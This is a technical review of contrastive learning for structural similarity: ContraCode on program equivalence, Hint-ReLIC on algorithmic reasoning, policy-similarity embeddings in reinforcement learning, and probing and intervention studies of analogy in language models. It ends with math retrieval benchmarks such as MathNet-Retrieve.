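Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, applied this idea to 1.8 million JavaScript functions from GitHub. Their method, ContraCode, uses 11 automatic transformations. One renames variables, another deletes code that has no effect, and a third does arithmetic in advance, replacing (2 + 3) * 4 with 20. Ten of the 11 preserve what a function does. The other drops about a tenth of the lines at random, which may change the result. The team included it to make the pairs' wording less alike.

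Random selections of these transformations produce up to 20 variants of each function. Two variants of the same function form a positive pair, and variants of other functions are negatives. The loss is InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.07 and a store of more than 100,000 negatives.

These pairs only partly separate function from wording. Jain and colleagues measured the edits needed to turn one program into the other as a share of the longer program's length. The average was 65% for positive pairs and 86% for negative pairs. Three-quarters of the positives were below 73%, and three-quarters of the negatives were above 82%, so shared wording was still a good clue that a pair was positive. The training also had no deliberate near-misses, such as a sorting function that puts the largest number first after a single < is changed to >.

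For the test, the team collected 274 human-written programs that solve 33 problems on HackerRank, a website for practising job interviews. They compared 2,065 pairs of programs that solve the same problem with 2,065 pairs that solve different ones. The score is the chance that a random same-problem pair has a higher cosine similarity than a random different-problem pair, so guessing gives 50%. In a harder version, they rewrote one program in each pair several times and kept the rewrite that hurt performance most.

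| Method | Original programs | Worst of 4 rewrites | Worst of 16 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the texts directly | 69.6 | 31.6 | 12.1 |
| Untrained network | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Filling in hidden words | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| ContraCode | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| ContraCode and filling in hidden words | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

On the original programs, ContraCode scored only 3.4 points more than an untrained network, so it had learned little about which programs by different people do the same thing. Its advantage was much larger on the rewritten programs, where the other methods did far worse than guessing. But although the programs were new, the rewrites came from the same family of transformations as the training pairs.

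In the last row of the table, the contrastive loss is combined with the usual training method for language models, in which the network fills in hidden words. This combination gave the best score on the original programs but removed most of the resistance to rewriting, so the two abilities should not be treated as one.

A separate experiment helps to distinguish the effect of the contrastive loss from that of the rewritten data. Jain and colleagues trained one network to fill in hidden words and another with the contrastive loss, both on the same rewritten programs. They then trained each to predict the type of each variable, such as text or number. The hidden-word network reached 40.9% accuracy and the contrastive network 46.9%. A network trained only on the prediction task reached 45.7%, so the contrastive loss added just over a point. With a different network design, the hidden-word, contrastive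 and task-only scores were 50.2%, 54.0% and 51.7%. On a second task, predicting the words in a function's name from its code, they were 12.5%, 17.2% and 16.9%.

Adding transformations to ordinary supervised training lowered the scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points in three experiments. This suggests that the extra data alone does not explain ContraCode's gains. However, the two experiments on variable types could use only the line-dropping transformation and one that splits words differently, so they don't test the compiler's rewrites.

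### Later tests on rewritten and unfamiliar code

The approach has since spread. *TRACE* (2025), a study of electronic circuits, describes contrastive learning with equivalent rewrites as a standard strategy in its field. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such training can repair the damage caused by rewriting code.

He and colleagues continued training four existing code models on Java and Python, using six code transformations. Ordinary InfoNCE can push apart two variants of the same function if they appear in the same batch as parts of different pairs. To avoid this, they treated every variant of a function as a positive for all the others. On rewritten test programs, the score for finding programs that do the same thing rose by a median of 8.1 points. The tests included C and C++, which were not in the extra training.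 The method recovered only part of the performance lost to rewriting, and they claim resistance only to the family of transformations used in training.

The paper also acknowledges that one of its six transformations does not always preserve a program's behavior. In Python, replacing `x += e` with `x = x + e` makes no difference when `x` is a number. When `x` is a list, the original changes the list itself, while the replacement creates a new one, so other variables that refer to the old list no longer reflect the change.

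Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, tested how well models transfer to new tasks rather than new wordings. The most widely used collection of matching programs covers only 43 tasks, and researchers usually split the pairs at random, so programs for the same task, such as computing Fibonacci numbers, appear in both the training and the test set. When Kitsios and colleagues kept the test tasks out of training, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed matches and false alarms) of three specialized models fell by 31% on average, while the scores of three general language models fell by only 3%.

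Replacing the final classifier of the specialized models with a contrastive one raised their scores on new tasks by 9% on average. This tests the contrastive part fairly directly and shows a limited benefit. In one case where scores did not improve, the contrastive model had learned a stricter definition of a match than the test used.

*Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) compares 14 embedding models for code. In the models that were good at finding programs that do the same thing, rewriting a function shifted its embedding by 5.5 on average, compared with 11.5 in the weaker models. But contrastive training did not guarantee small shifts. UniXcoder, which Kitsios and colleagues list among the contrastively trained models, had an embedding shift of 45.3 when the rewrite added dead or bogus code.

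### Inputs that lead to the same next step

Two programs can return the same results but work in very different ways. A finer definition of sameness compares their individual steps. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) grouped inputs by the next step an algorithm performs on them.

Their example is bubble sort, which goes through a list and swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. Given [2, 1, 3], it first compares 2 with 1 and swaps them. Given [2, 1, 5, 3], it does the same. Given [2, 5, 1, 3], it first compares 2 with 5 and leaves them in place. The last two lists contain the same numbers but lead to different first steps, so they are near-misses under this definition.

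Researchers trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, to imitate textbook algorithms from the CLRS-30 benchmark. The benchmark includes "hints", which record the algorithm's state after each step. Earlier networks learned directly from these hints and often failed on inputs larger than those in training.

Bevilacqua and colleagues divided an algorithm's state at each step into the part that determines the next step and the rest. In bubble sort, only the two numbers being compared determine the next step. The team enlarged each input in ways meant to leave the next step unchanged, without giving the network the division itself. For example, they added numbers to the end of a list or an unconnected piece to a graph. They reused the steps recorded for the original input instead of running the algorithm on the enlarged one.

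Suppose a search through a graph has just reached point 4 from point 2. The network computes a vector for every point that could have led to point 4. The anchor is the vector for "4 from 2" in the original graph, and the positive is the vector for "4 from 2" in the enlarged graph. The negatives are the vectors for "4 from" every other point in the enlarged graph. The loss for one anchor is

L = −ln( exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ) + α · KL

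where s₊ and sₖ are dot products with the positive and with negative number k. Unlike InfoNCE, the formula leaves the positive out of the sum. KL penalizes differences between the network's probabilities under different enlargements, and α sets the weight of that penalty. The positive and the negatives all come from the same enlarged graph, so the network can't tell them apart by the size of the graph.

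The complete method, Hint-ReLIC, also adds an arrow from B to A wherever the hints contain an arrow from A to B. The table shows, in per cent, how well each version predicted the final output on larger inputs. The last row is a plain average over all 17 algorithms.

| Algorithm | No hints | Ordinary hints | Ordinary hints, reversed arrows | Contrastive loss | Contrastive loss, reversed arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
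| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 77.2 | 95.2 |
| Quicksort | 71.6 | 70.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 | 93.3 |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6 | 38.5 | 31.4 | 81.4 | 76.8 |
| Floyd-Warshall (shortest paths) | 40.8 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 57.4 | 72.2 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 50.4 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Average of 17 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 85.4 | 93.0 |

Ordinary hints lowered the average compared with no hints. Reversing the arrows raised it by 1.5 points, adding the contrastive loss raised it by 6.4, and doing both raised it by 14.1. When both versions used reversed arrows, the one with the contrastive loss did better on 16 of the 17 algorithms. This is strong evidence that the complete method generalizes to larger inputs, although much of its gain depends on reversing the arrows, which is unrelated to contrast.

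The experiments don't separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of data augmentation, because the paper doesn't include a network trained on the enlarged inputs with the ordinary hint loss. The enlarged inputs had at most one point more than the largest training input, so they did not expose the network to the sizes in the test. They could still have helped by adding variety.

The largest gain was on heapsort, whose score nearly tripled, and it is also hard to explain by defining inputs as the same when they share the next step. According to the paper's appendix, the recorded steps remain exactly right after numbers are added to the end of a list for insertion sort, but not for the other three sorting algorithms. Heapsort would often take different steps on the longer list. Bevilacqua and colleagues argue that the loss still trains the network to ignore numbers that play no part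 in the current step. That is plausible, but it relies on a looser idea of sameness than having the same next step.

### Whether the network follows the algorithm

A network can give the right final output without following the algorithm. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) examines the benchmark's own baseline network for insertion sort. According to the summary in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026), the network learned its hints only weakly. A decoder could often read the finished list from the network's internal state before the algorithm would have finished sorting, which suggests that the network took a shortcut.

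Learning the hints perfectly may not be enough either. The network in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* reproduced every hint in training, but on graphs outside its training range it marked points as reached before the search had arrived at them. These findings concern other networks, so they don't show that Hint-ReLIC has the same fault. But Hint-ReLIC's scores measure only the final output, not whether its steps are right.

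*FloydNet* (2026) casts some doubt on the need for hints. Its network, trained without hints on inputs of size 16, reached high accuracy at size 160 on breadth-first search, shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. The version with hints did less well, but it had 8 layers instead of 32 to 80, so the comparison is uneven. These were also among the easier problems in 2023, when Bevilacqua's network without hints scored between 85% and almost 100% on problems of this kind.

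### States that call for the same actions

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) compares states by their best actions now and at every later step, because comparing only the next action can miss an important difference. For example, two drivers on a motorway may both need to keep going straight, although one has to leave at the next exit and the other doesn't.

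Their main test is a simple video game in which a white block moves towards a grey obstacle. The block can move right or jump, and it has to jump at one exact distance from the obstacle. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can have 11 heights, which gives 286 tasks. The agent trained on 18 of these and was tested on the other 268. The floor height is a surface feature, while the distance to the obstacle determines the correct action.

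For a game without chance, Agarwal and colleagues define the distance between states x and y as

d(x, y) = D(x, y) + γ d(x′, y′)

D(x, y) is 0 if the best actions in the two states are the same and 1 if they differ. x′ and y′ are the states that follow the best actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later differences less weight. When chance affects the next state, the last term instead compares the two probability distributions over next states.

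Suppose the best actions from x are right, jump, right, those from y are right, right, jump, and all later actions are right. The first actions agree and the next two differ, so with γ = 0.99 the distance is 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97. If both blocks were equally far from their obstacles, the distance would be 0 whatever the floor heights. A definition based only on the next action would give a distance of 0 in both cases.

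The method turns distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, Γ = exp(−d/β). In the jumping game β is 0.01, so a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1 and a distance of 1.97 gives practically 0. For each state in one task, the positive is the most similar state on the best path through another task, and the rest of that path supplies the negatives. The loss is a weighted form of InfoNCE:

L = −ln( Γ₊ exp(s₊/τ) / ( Γ₊ exp(s₊/τ) + Σ (1 − Γₖ) exp(sₖ/τ) ) )

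Here Γ₊ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, and Γₖ is the similarity between the anchor and negative k. The weight 1 − Γₖ removes a negative that is equivalent to the anchor. After the jump, for example, the best action is to move right in every state until the end, so the loss doesn't push these states apart. ContraCode has no such weight, so it can push apart two programmers' versions of the same function.

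Every positive pair joins two different tasks, so the loss also directly pulls matching states together across floor heights, which near-misses alone could not do. The positive and its negatives come from the same task, so the model can't use floor height to identify the positive.

The agent learned by imitating the best paths through the 18 training tasks, with the contrastive loss added. The "wide" arrangement spread the training tasks across the range of positions and heights. The "narrow" one placed them close together, so most test tasks lay outside their range. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs.

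| Training | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Contrastive loss | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random image filters | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random image filters and contrastive loss | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The last two rows separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of data augmentation, because both agents trained on images altered by the same kind of random filter. The loss added between 12 and 36 points. The team tuned each method's settings on unseen tasks right next to the wide training tasks, which may inflate the wide scores somewhat. The loss still helped in the other two arrangements, which used the same settings, but in the narrow arrangement the agent solved only tasks close to those in training.

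The choice of distance mattered as much as the contrastive loss. Agarwal and colleagues also tried bisimulation, an older measure that compares the rewards that follow from two states. In the jumping game, it matches states at the same distance from the start, even if the agent should jump in one and not in the other. When the same contrastive loss used this measure, the agent solved 23.1% of the wide tasks, less than half as many as with the image filters and no contrastive training.

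Augmentation can do similar harm. In another version of the game, the block has to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. The random filters change colours, which removes the feature that separates the two kinds of task. Agents with the filters alone solved 6.2% of new red tasks, compared with 37.9% for the contrastive loss alone and 29.8% for both together.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved a limit on how far an agent departs from its own best behaviour when it copies the best action from the most similar state in another task. The total difference, with later steps discounted by γ, is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two starting states. At γ = 0.99 this limit is informative only for distances below about 0.5. Two blocks that should jump one step apart have a distance of nearly 2, so in this game the limit is informative for little more than exact matches.

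The method needs a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the training tasks, but not a perfect one. It worked almost as well when the distances came from policies that chose the wrong action up to 40% of the time. The team also used learned policies in six simulated robot tasks, where the agent trained in front of two background videos and then faced 30 new ones. Agents with the contrastive loss had higher average scores on all six tasks than agents that started from the same learned policies without it. With five runs per task, only the gains in running and walking clearly exceeded the variation between runs.

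### Two sorting algorithms under three definitions

| | ContraCode | Hint-ReLIC | Policy similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "same" | Same output | Same next step | Same best actions, now and later |
| Needed in advance | A compiler | Recorded steps and a way to enlarge inputs | A near-optimal policy for the training tasks |
| New in the main test | Programs by other people | Larger inputs | Obstacle positions and floor heights |
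| Control for the augmented data | Another loss on the same rewritten programs, for predicting variable types and function names | None | The same image filters without the loss |

Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and moves each into place among the earlier ones. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both return the same list for every input, so a definition of similarity based on output groups them together. They are separated if the definition is based on the next step, because insertion sort begins with a comparison and merge sort begins by cutting the list.

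Conversely, a correct bubble sort and a faulty copy that stops after one pass take the same steps at first, but often return different lists. The next-step definition groups them together during that first pass, and the output definition separates them.

The two correct sorts show the same behaviour over time if returning the finished list is the only action, but not if each comparison or cut counts as an action. As with the equation trees for word problems, someone has to choose the level of description before a computer can produce the labels.

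ContraCode's training pairs are narrower than its definition. Jain and colleagues illustrate their transformations with a merge sort, and every variant is still a merge sort. If the GitHub data also contained an insertion sort, the loss would treat it as a negative and push the two apart. But the HackerRank test counts any two correct solutions as a match. This mismatch may be one reason ContraCode improved so little on unmodified programs.

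## Structural similarity in language models without a contrastive objective, 2025 and 2026

General language models overtook the contrastive solvers without training on pairs of problems matched by equation. One explanation is that learning to predict the next word already makes a model represent structure. If so, a contrastive objective would be unnecessary, or would only bring out structure the model already represents.

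The loss for next-word prediction gives some reason to expect this. At each position in a text, the model computes a vector h and scores every word in its vocabulary by the dot product of h with that word's own vector. The loss is

L = −ln( exp(h · w₊) / Σ exp(h · wₖ) )

where w₊ is the vector of the word that actually comes next, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This has the same form as InfoNCE, with the next word as the positive and all the other words as negatives. Suppose the training text includes worked solutions. After "24", the solution to the baker's division problem continues with "÷". The runner's solution does the same after "45", but the near-miss continues with "−". To predict all three, the model needs vectors for the baker and the runner that both score highly with "÷", and a vector for the near-miss that does not.

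However, the loss has this effect only at that position and only as far as the prediction requires. The average vector of the whole problem can still mostly encode surface details, such as a bakery setting. Li's team had already seen signs of grouping by structure in 2021, in the deeper layers of a solver trained only to write equations.

### Logic in the changes between steps

In *The Geometry of Reasoning* (October 2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues (not the Zhou team behind *Learning by Analogy*) argue that next-word training can lead a model to represent logic independently of topic and language. To test this, they had GPT-5 write 30 logical derivations of 8 to 16 steps and rewrite each one for 20 topics in four languages.

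The team ran these texts through six open models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. For each step, they averaged the vectors of its words in the model's last layer, so each derivation became a path of points. They compared the paths by position, by the change from each point to the next, and by curvature. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points, so a sharper bend gives a larger number. The table shows the average similarity for Llama 3 8B.

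| What the team compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Change between steps | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Curvature | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The positions depend most on the text's language, while the changes between positions and the curvature depend most on its logic. For example, suppose an English derivation passes through the points (10, 0), (10, 1) and (11, 1), and its Japanese version passes through (0, 10), (0, 11) and (1, 11). The starting points have a cosine of 0, but both paths go up by one and then right by one. Subtracting each point from the next removes whatever stays constant throughout the text, including its language.

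As a control, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps and ran the texts through Qwen3 0.6B. The similarity in curvature between derivations with the same logic fell from 0.53 to 0.02, while their similarity in position hardly changed. The similarity in curvature therefore depends on the order of the steps, but this control doesn't isolate logic, because versions of a derivation may also share a surface pattern, such as a short sentence at step four or an "if" at step six, and shuffling destroys that too.

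The team did not study the models' answers, so their measures have no established link to correct reasoning. The first row of the table is the most relevant for cosine search, and a search on those vectors would mostly find texts in the same language.

### Stories aligned word by word

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (November 2025) connected the arrangement of a model's vectors to its answers. In each of 360 questions, the model read a source story and had to choose between an analogous story that shared few words with it and a distractor that shared many of its nouns. They asked each question twice, with the options reversed the second time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Guessing independently each time would score 25%. Llama-2-13b-chat scored 42%, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it 61% and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 55%.

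To measure how well two stories correspond, the team defined the Mutual Alignment Score. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has a vector at every layer. For a given layer, the score compares every token in one story with every token in the other by cosine. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's closest counterpart. The score is

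MAS = number of mutual best matches / min(m, n)

where m and n are the numbers of tokens in the two stories. Suppose three words from the baker's problem and three from the runner's have these cosines:

| | runner | kilometres | stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| baker | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| rolls | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| bags | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

"Baker" and "runner" are a mutual best match, and so are "rolls" and "kilometres". "Bags" is closest to "kilometres", but "kilometres" is closer to "rolls", so "bags" is unmatched and the score is 2/3. This rule resembles the one-to-one mapping in Gentner's theory, but it counts every mutual match, including one between two full stops.

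When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor at every depth, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model answered wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. Shared nouns can't explain the pattern in the correct answers, because they would favour the distractor. But the result is a correlation, and some questions may have clearer analogies, which would make them easier to answer and also raise their alignment scores.

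Lee and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish source-and-analogy pairs from source-and-distractor pairs. The probes averaged 82.9% accuracy across layers 20 to 30. This is weaker evidence than the alignment scores, because the distractors were chosen for the nouns they share with the source. A probe could do well by classifying pairs with many repeated nouns as not analogous, which is the reversed shortcut that a contrastive network can learn from near-misses.

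### What probes find and what prompts bring out

Even a probe without such a shortcut shows only that information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read. Suppose a network's internal state contains two numbers, one for a problem's setting and one for its equation, and the network's output depends only on the first. A probe trained on the second number would identify the equation perfectly, even though changing that number would never change the network's answer. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may hold the information in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

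*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, April 2026) compared probes with the answers models gave when prompted. One task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. The other was to find phrases that mirror one another in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened". The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every false one.

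| Method | Stories | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, Llama 3 1B | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Best probe, Llama 3 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Distance between phrases in the sermon | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Prompting, Llama 3 1B | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Prompting, Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Prompting, GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues take the gap between the probe's score of 0.93 and the 0.18 from prompting as a sign that the small model contains knowledge of the phrases that prompting doesn't bring out. But the probe may have learned mostly where the phrases were. It worked on vectors computed from the whole sermon, which can carry information about position, while the team shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove that clue. Parallel phrases are usually close together, and ranking the candidates by distance alone gave 0.98, better than the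 probe.

Probing and prompting both score 0.35 on the stories, but this may mean that both failed. When prompted, the small Llama models rank a true match above a false one only 45 to 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, so 0.35 is about what guessing would score on the lists they ranked. It is hard to tell how far above chance the probe's 0.35 was, because the paper gives the numbers of true and false matches in the probe's lists only as "X" and "Y".

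The scores of 0.82 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are better evidence of sensitivity to structure, because the false matches included stories that looked like the original but had a different moral. Both versions date from the last two months of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The scores also don't show whether next-word training alone accounts for them, because both companies train their models further and only partly describe how.

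The card-sorting test of GPT-5 Thinking from August 2025 also relies on a model's written answers. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer reports that the model sorted his 60 exam questions into 18 categories. It put eight questions under forces and Newton's laws and five under energy, work and power, groups a physicist might form by method. Other categories, such as optics, circuits and fluids, were more like chapter titles. Kortemeyer judged that the categories fell "squarely in between" surface features and general principles. For example, the model did not group mechanics and electromagnetism problems together under conservation of energy.

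The model was instructed to sort by "similarity of solution", so the test doesn't show how it would have sorted without that instruction. Topic and method also went together in the circuit problems, as they did in the 1981 textbook problems, so the model could have grouped them by either.

### Changing the internal states

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. Lee and colleagues did this with word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and could not find the answer without the first pair. Qwen2.5-14B still got 1,122 of these 2,600 analogies wrong.

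The team first blocked the last word from drawing information directly from particular earlier words. Blocking "*Persuasion*" had little effect, while blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. They then converted the vectors at those positions into text by inserting them into another prompt. They could recover the relation "author of" much more easily when the model had answered correctly.

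Next, they tried to repair wrong answers. They replaced the first pair with one from an analogy the model had solved, such as another book and its author. If that failed, they copied the vector for the second name into the position of the word "as".

| Share of wrong answers | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Remaining errors corrected by copying | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
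| Corrected in all | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

The copying experiment is evidence that a model can represent a relation and still fail to transfer it to where it is needed. The figures are probably somewhat high, because the team reports results for the pair of layers that worked best. The interventions also covered only word analogies. Lee and colleagues did not test whether altering the alignment between stories would change the model's choice.

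*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, February 2026) most clearly separates the information present in a model from the information that drives its answer. It covers seven relations, such as "opposite of" and "plural of", in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Each relation appeared as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one unsolved item.

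The team ranked each model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, in two ways:

- **Effect on the answer.** They spoiled the examples in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold" instead of "hot" with "cold". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
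- **Grouping by relation.** They computed the cosines between a head's outputs on all pairs of prompts, and checked whether prompts with the same relation were closer together regardless of format.

In each of the four models, the two lists shared none of their top five heads and zero to four of their top 20. The heads that most affected the answer grouped prompts largely by format. Their combined outputs for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one prompt was an open question and the other was multiple choice. An earlier paper by the same team, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), had also found that these outputs changed with format.

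Opiełka and colleagues also tested whether either set of heads could steer a model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt containing three examples of opposites, two English-to-French translations, and then the word "salty". Without intervention, the model mostly began the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The team then added the summed output of one set of heads, taken from other prompts about opposites. The table shows which token gained most.

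| Format of the other prompts | Heads that drive the answer | Heads that group by relation |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word for sweet, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

So the heads that group by relation can influence an answer, and their contribution carries over better to new formats. Across all the relations, though, their effect was smaller when the formats matched, and they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The team suggests that these heads may recognize a relation that other heads then apply, or may serve as a backup. The heads were ranked by changing one at a time, so the ranking could have missed heads that matter only in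 combination.

This complicates the case for a contrastive objective. Contrastive training could sharpen the grouping in heads that already group cleanly without changing how the model answers. For an embedding used only for search, selecting the right heads might be enough.

### Analogy learned from scratch

Pretrained models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely tell which texts a model learned a relation from. In another study from February 2026, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues therefore trained small networks on invented facts. The default network had one layer and one attention head. It learned to predict the last symbol of short sequences, without a contrastive loss.

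The facts describe two groups of objects whose relations match, as in the comparison of the atom to the solar system. One fact might be "sun, attracts, planet" and another "nucleus, attracts, electron". A special symbol f connects counterparts, as in "sun, f, nucleus". In the test, the network must complete "planet, f" with "electron", a correspondence absent from training. It has to use the matching relations, because the symbols have no meaning of their own.

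The network first memorized the training facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later solved the analogies. To track the arrangement of the embeddings, the team used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the embeddings of two objects, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if they are counterparts and 0 otherwise. A low energy means counterparts lie close together. The energy fell substantially before the network began to solve the analogies. Meanwhile, the vector for f came to match the vector from an object's embedding to its counterpart's, so the network could find "electron" by adding f to "planet". The team acknowledges that the energy also depends on the length of the embeddings. Halving every embedding would reduce the energy to a quarter without changing the arrangement.

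Relational structure can therefore emerge in an embedding without a contrastive loss. But this training came close to supplying positive pairs, because the facts with f specified which objects correspond. By default, the team withheld one of the ten correspondences for the network to infer. When they withheld 90%, the network never learned to infer the missing ones. It could still learn analogies in a version without f, but with more difficulty.

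The ability was also fragile in other ways:

- **Data.** With only 100 different relations, the network did not learn analogies, probably because too few relations distinguished one object from another. With 1,000, some networks learned them and later lost the ability.
- **Optimisation.** Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, sped up learning at low settings. At a high setting it prevented analogy, although the network could still chain relations.
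- **Scale.** Networks with 64 numbers per embedding almost never succeeded. Those with 128 or 256 succeeded more often, but 512 made analogy harder to learn again. Deeper networks also did worse at first, but they recovered once the team adjusted the learning rate, so part of the problem was tuning.

Chaining relations improved steadily with size, so better performance on one kind of reasoning does not guarantee the other.

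The team looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), using prompts that described two small groups of abstract symbols. In the later layers, the energy fell as the probability of the correct answer rose. They found similar results in Llama models and on analogies in ordinary language. They describe this evidence as mostly correlational and leave altering the arrangement directly to future work.

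### When similarity comes too late

The order of training can matter as much as its content. In March 2026, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved this for a simplified one-layer network. Their task uses three facts of the following kind:

1. A chair is used for resting.
2. A sofa is used for resting.
3. A sofa is classified as furniture.

The network is trained on three facts. The first two establish that a chair and a sofa are similar, and the third is that a sofa is furniture. The test is whether the network also classifies a chair as furniture. If it learns the first two facts before the third, it gives the chair and the sofa almost the same internal vector, so whatever it then learns about the sofa also applies to the chair. Training on all three facts together also works if the similarity facts appear often enough.

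If the network learns facts 1 and 3 first and fact 2 last, it can fit each stage of training and still do no better than guessing on the test. At first, nothing connects the chair with the sofa, so their vectors stay nearly at right angles. The network later learns that both are for resting, but as two separate facts.

In the proof, only the last layer can change in the second stage, after the vectors are fixed, which makes this failure more likely. Xu and colleagues so also trained complete models in which every layer could change. The table shows how often the model transferred the attribute.

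| Model | All facts together | Similarity first | Similarity completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, invented facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B, ordinary facts | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ordinary facts | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ordinary facts | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Every model did worst with the late order, but the failure was much less complete with ordinary facts. The models' pretraining data probably included the fact that chairs are furniture, so some correct answers may not reflect transfer. Forgetting could also explain part of the drop, since training on the category facts ended before the last stage.

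The vectors mostly followed the same pattern. In Llama-3-1B, however, the paired objects were slightly more similar after joint training than when the model learned similarity first, yet the model transferred fewer attributes. In Qwen-3-8B, ordinary cosine similarity barely differed among the three training orders. The expected pattern appeared only when the team kept the strongest 20% of certain internal activations.

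This mechanism also works for any shared property, structural or not. A network that learns that two problems are both about bakeries may apply the method of one to the other, which is the mistake that the near-miss tends to cause. Being used for resting is closer to an attribute in Gentner's sense than to a system of relations, so the experiments test a simple form of analogy.

If the effect of order holds more widely, it could make it harder to add structural training to a finished model, which has already learned many facts and methods separately. A contrastive loss might avoid this problem because it acts on the vectors directly, whereas Xu's late training only added another fact for the model to predict.

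## Retrieval tests that set wording against structure, 2024 to 2026

Companies already use contrastive training to turn finished language models into embedding models for search. A typical positive pair joins a question with a page that answers it, and the negatives are other pages. The question and its page usually share a subject and many words, so the model can lower its loss by matching wording, meaning or both. Most search tests contain pairs of the same kind, so a high score doesn't show whether the model relies on wording or meaning.

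In 2024, Su and colleagues released BRIGHT, an early test that separates wording from meaning. In its mathematical parts, a document counts as relevant if it shares a theorem or a solving method with the query. In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) object that BRIGHT and some later tests depend on costly expert labels and define relevance narrowly. A search system can lose points for returning a useful document that doesn't fit the definition. A much larger test from 2026 has the same problem.

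### Olympiad problems in three disguises

Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MATHNET*, collected 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries and used about 15,000 of them to build a search test called MathNet-Retrieve. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each problem at three levels of disguise and also write near-misses, about three per problem. One original asks for all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, either d + 1 divides n or d + 1 is prime. Its variants look like this:

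- **Easy.** The letters change and the two conditions swap places.
- **Medium.** "Is prime" becomes "has exactly two divisors", and the statement about division becomes one about remainders.
- **Hard.** A theatre manager arranges n seats into grids and considers making each row one seat longer.
- **Near-miss.** The wording stays close to the original, but the condition now concerns numbers d whose square divides n + 1.

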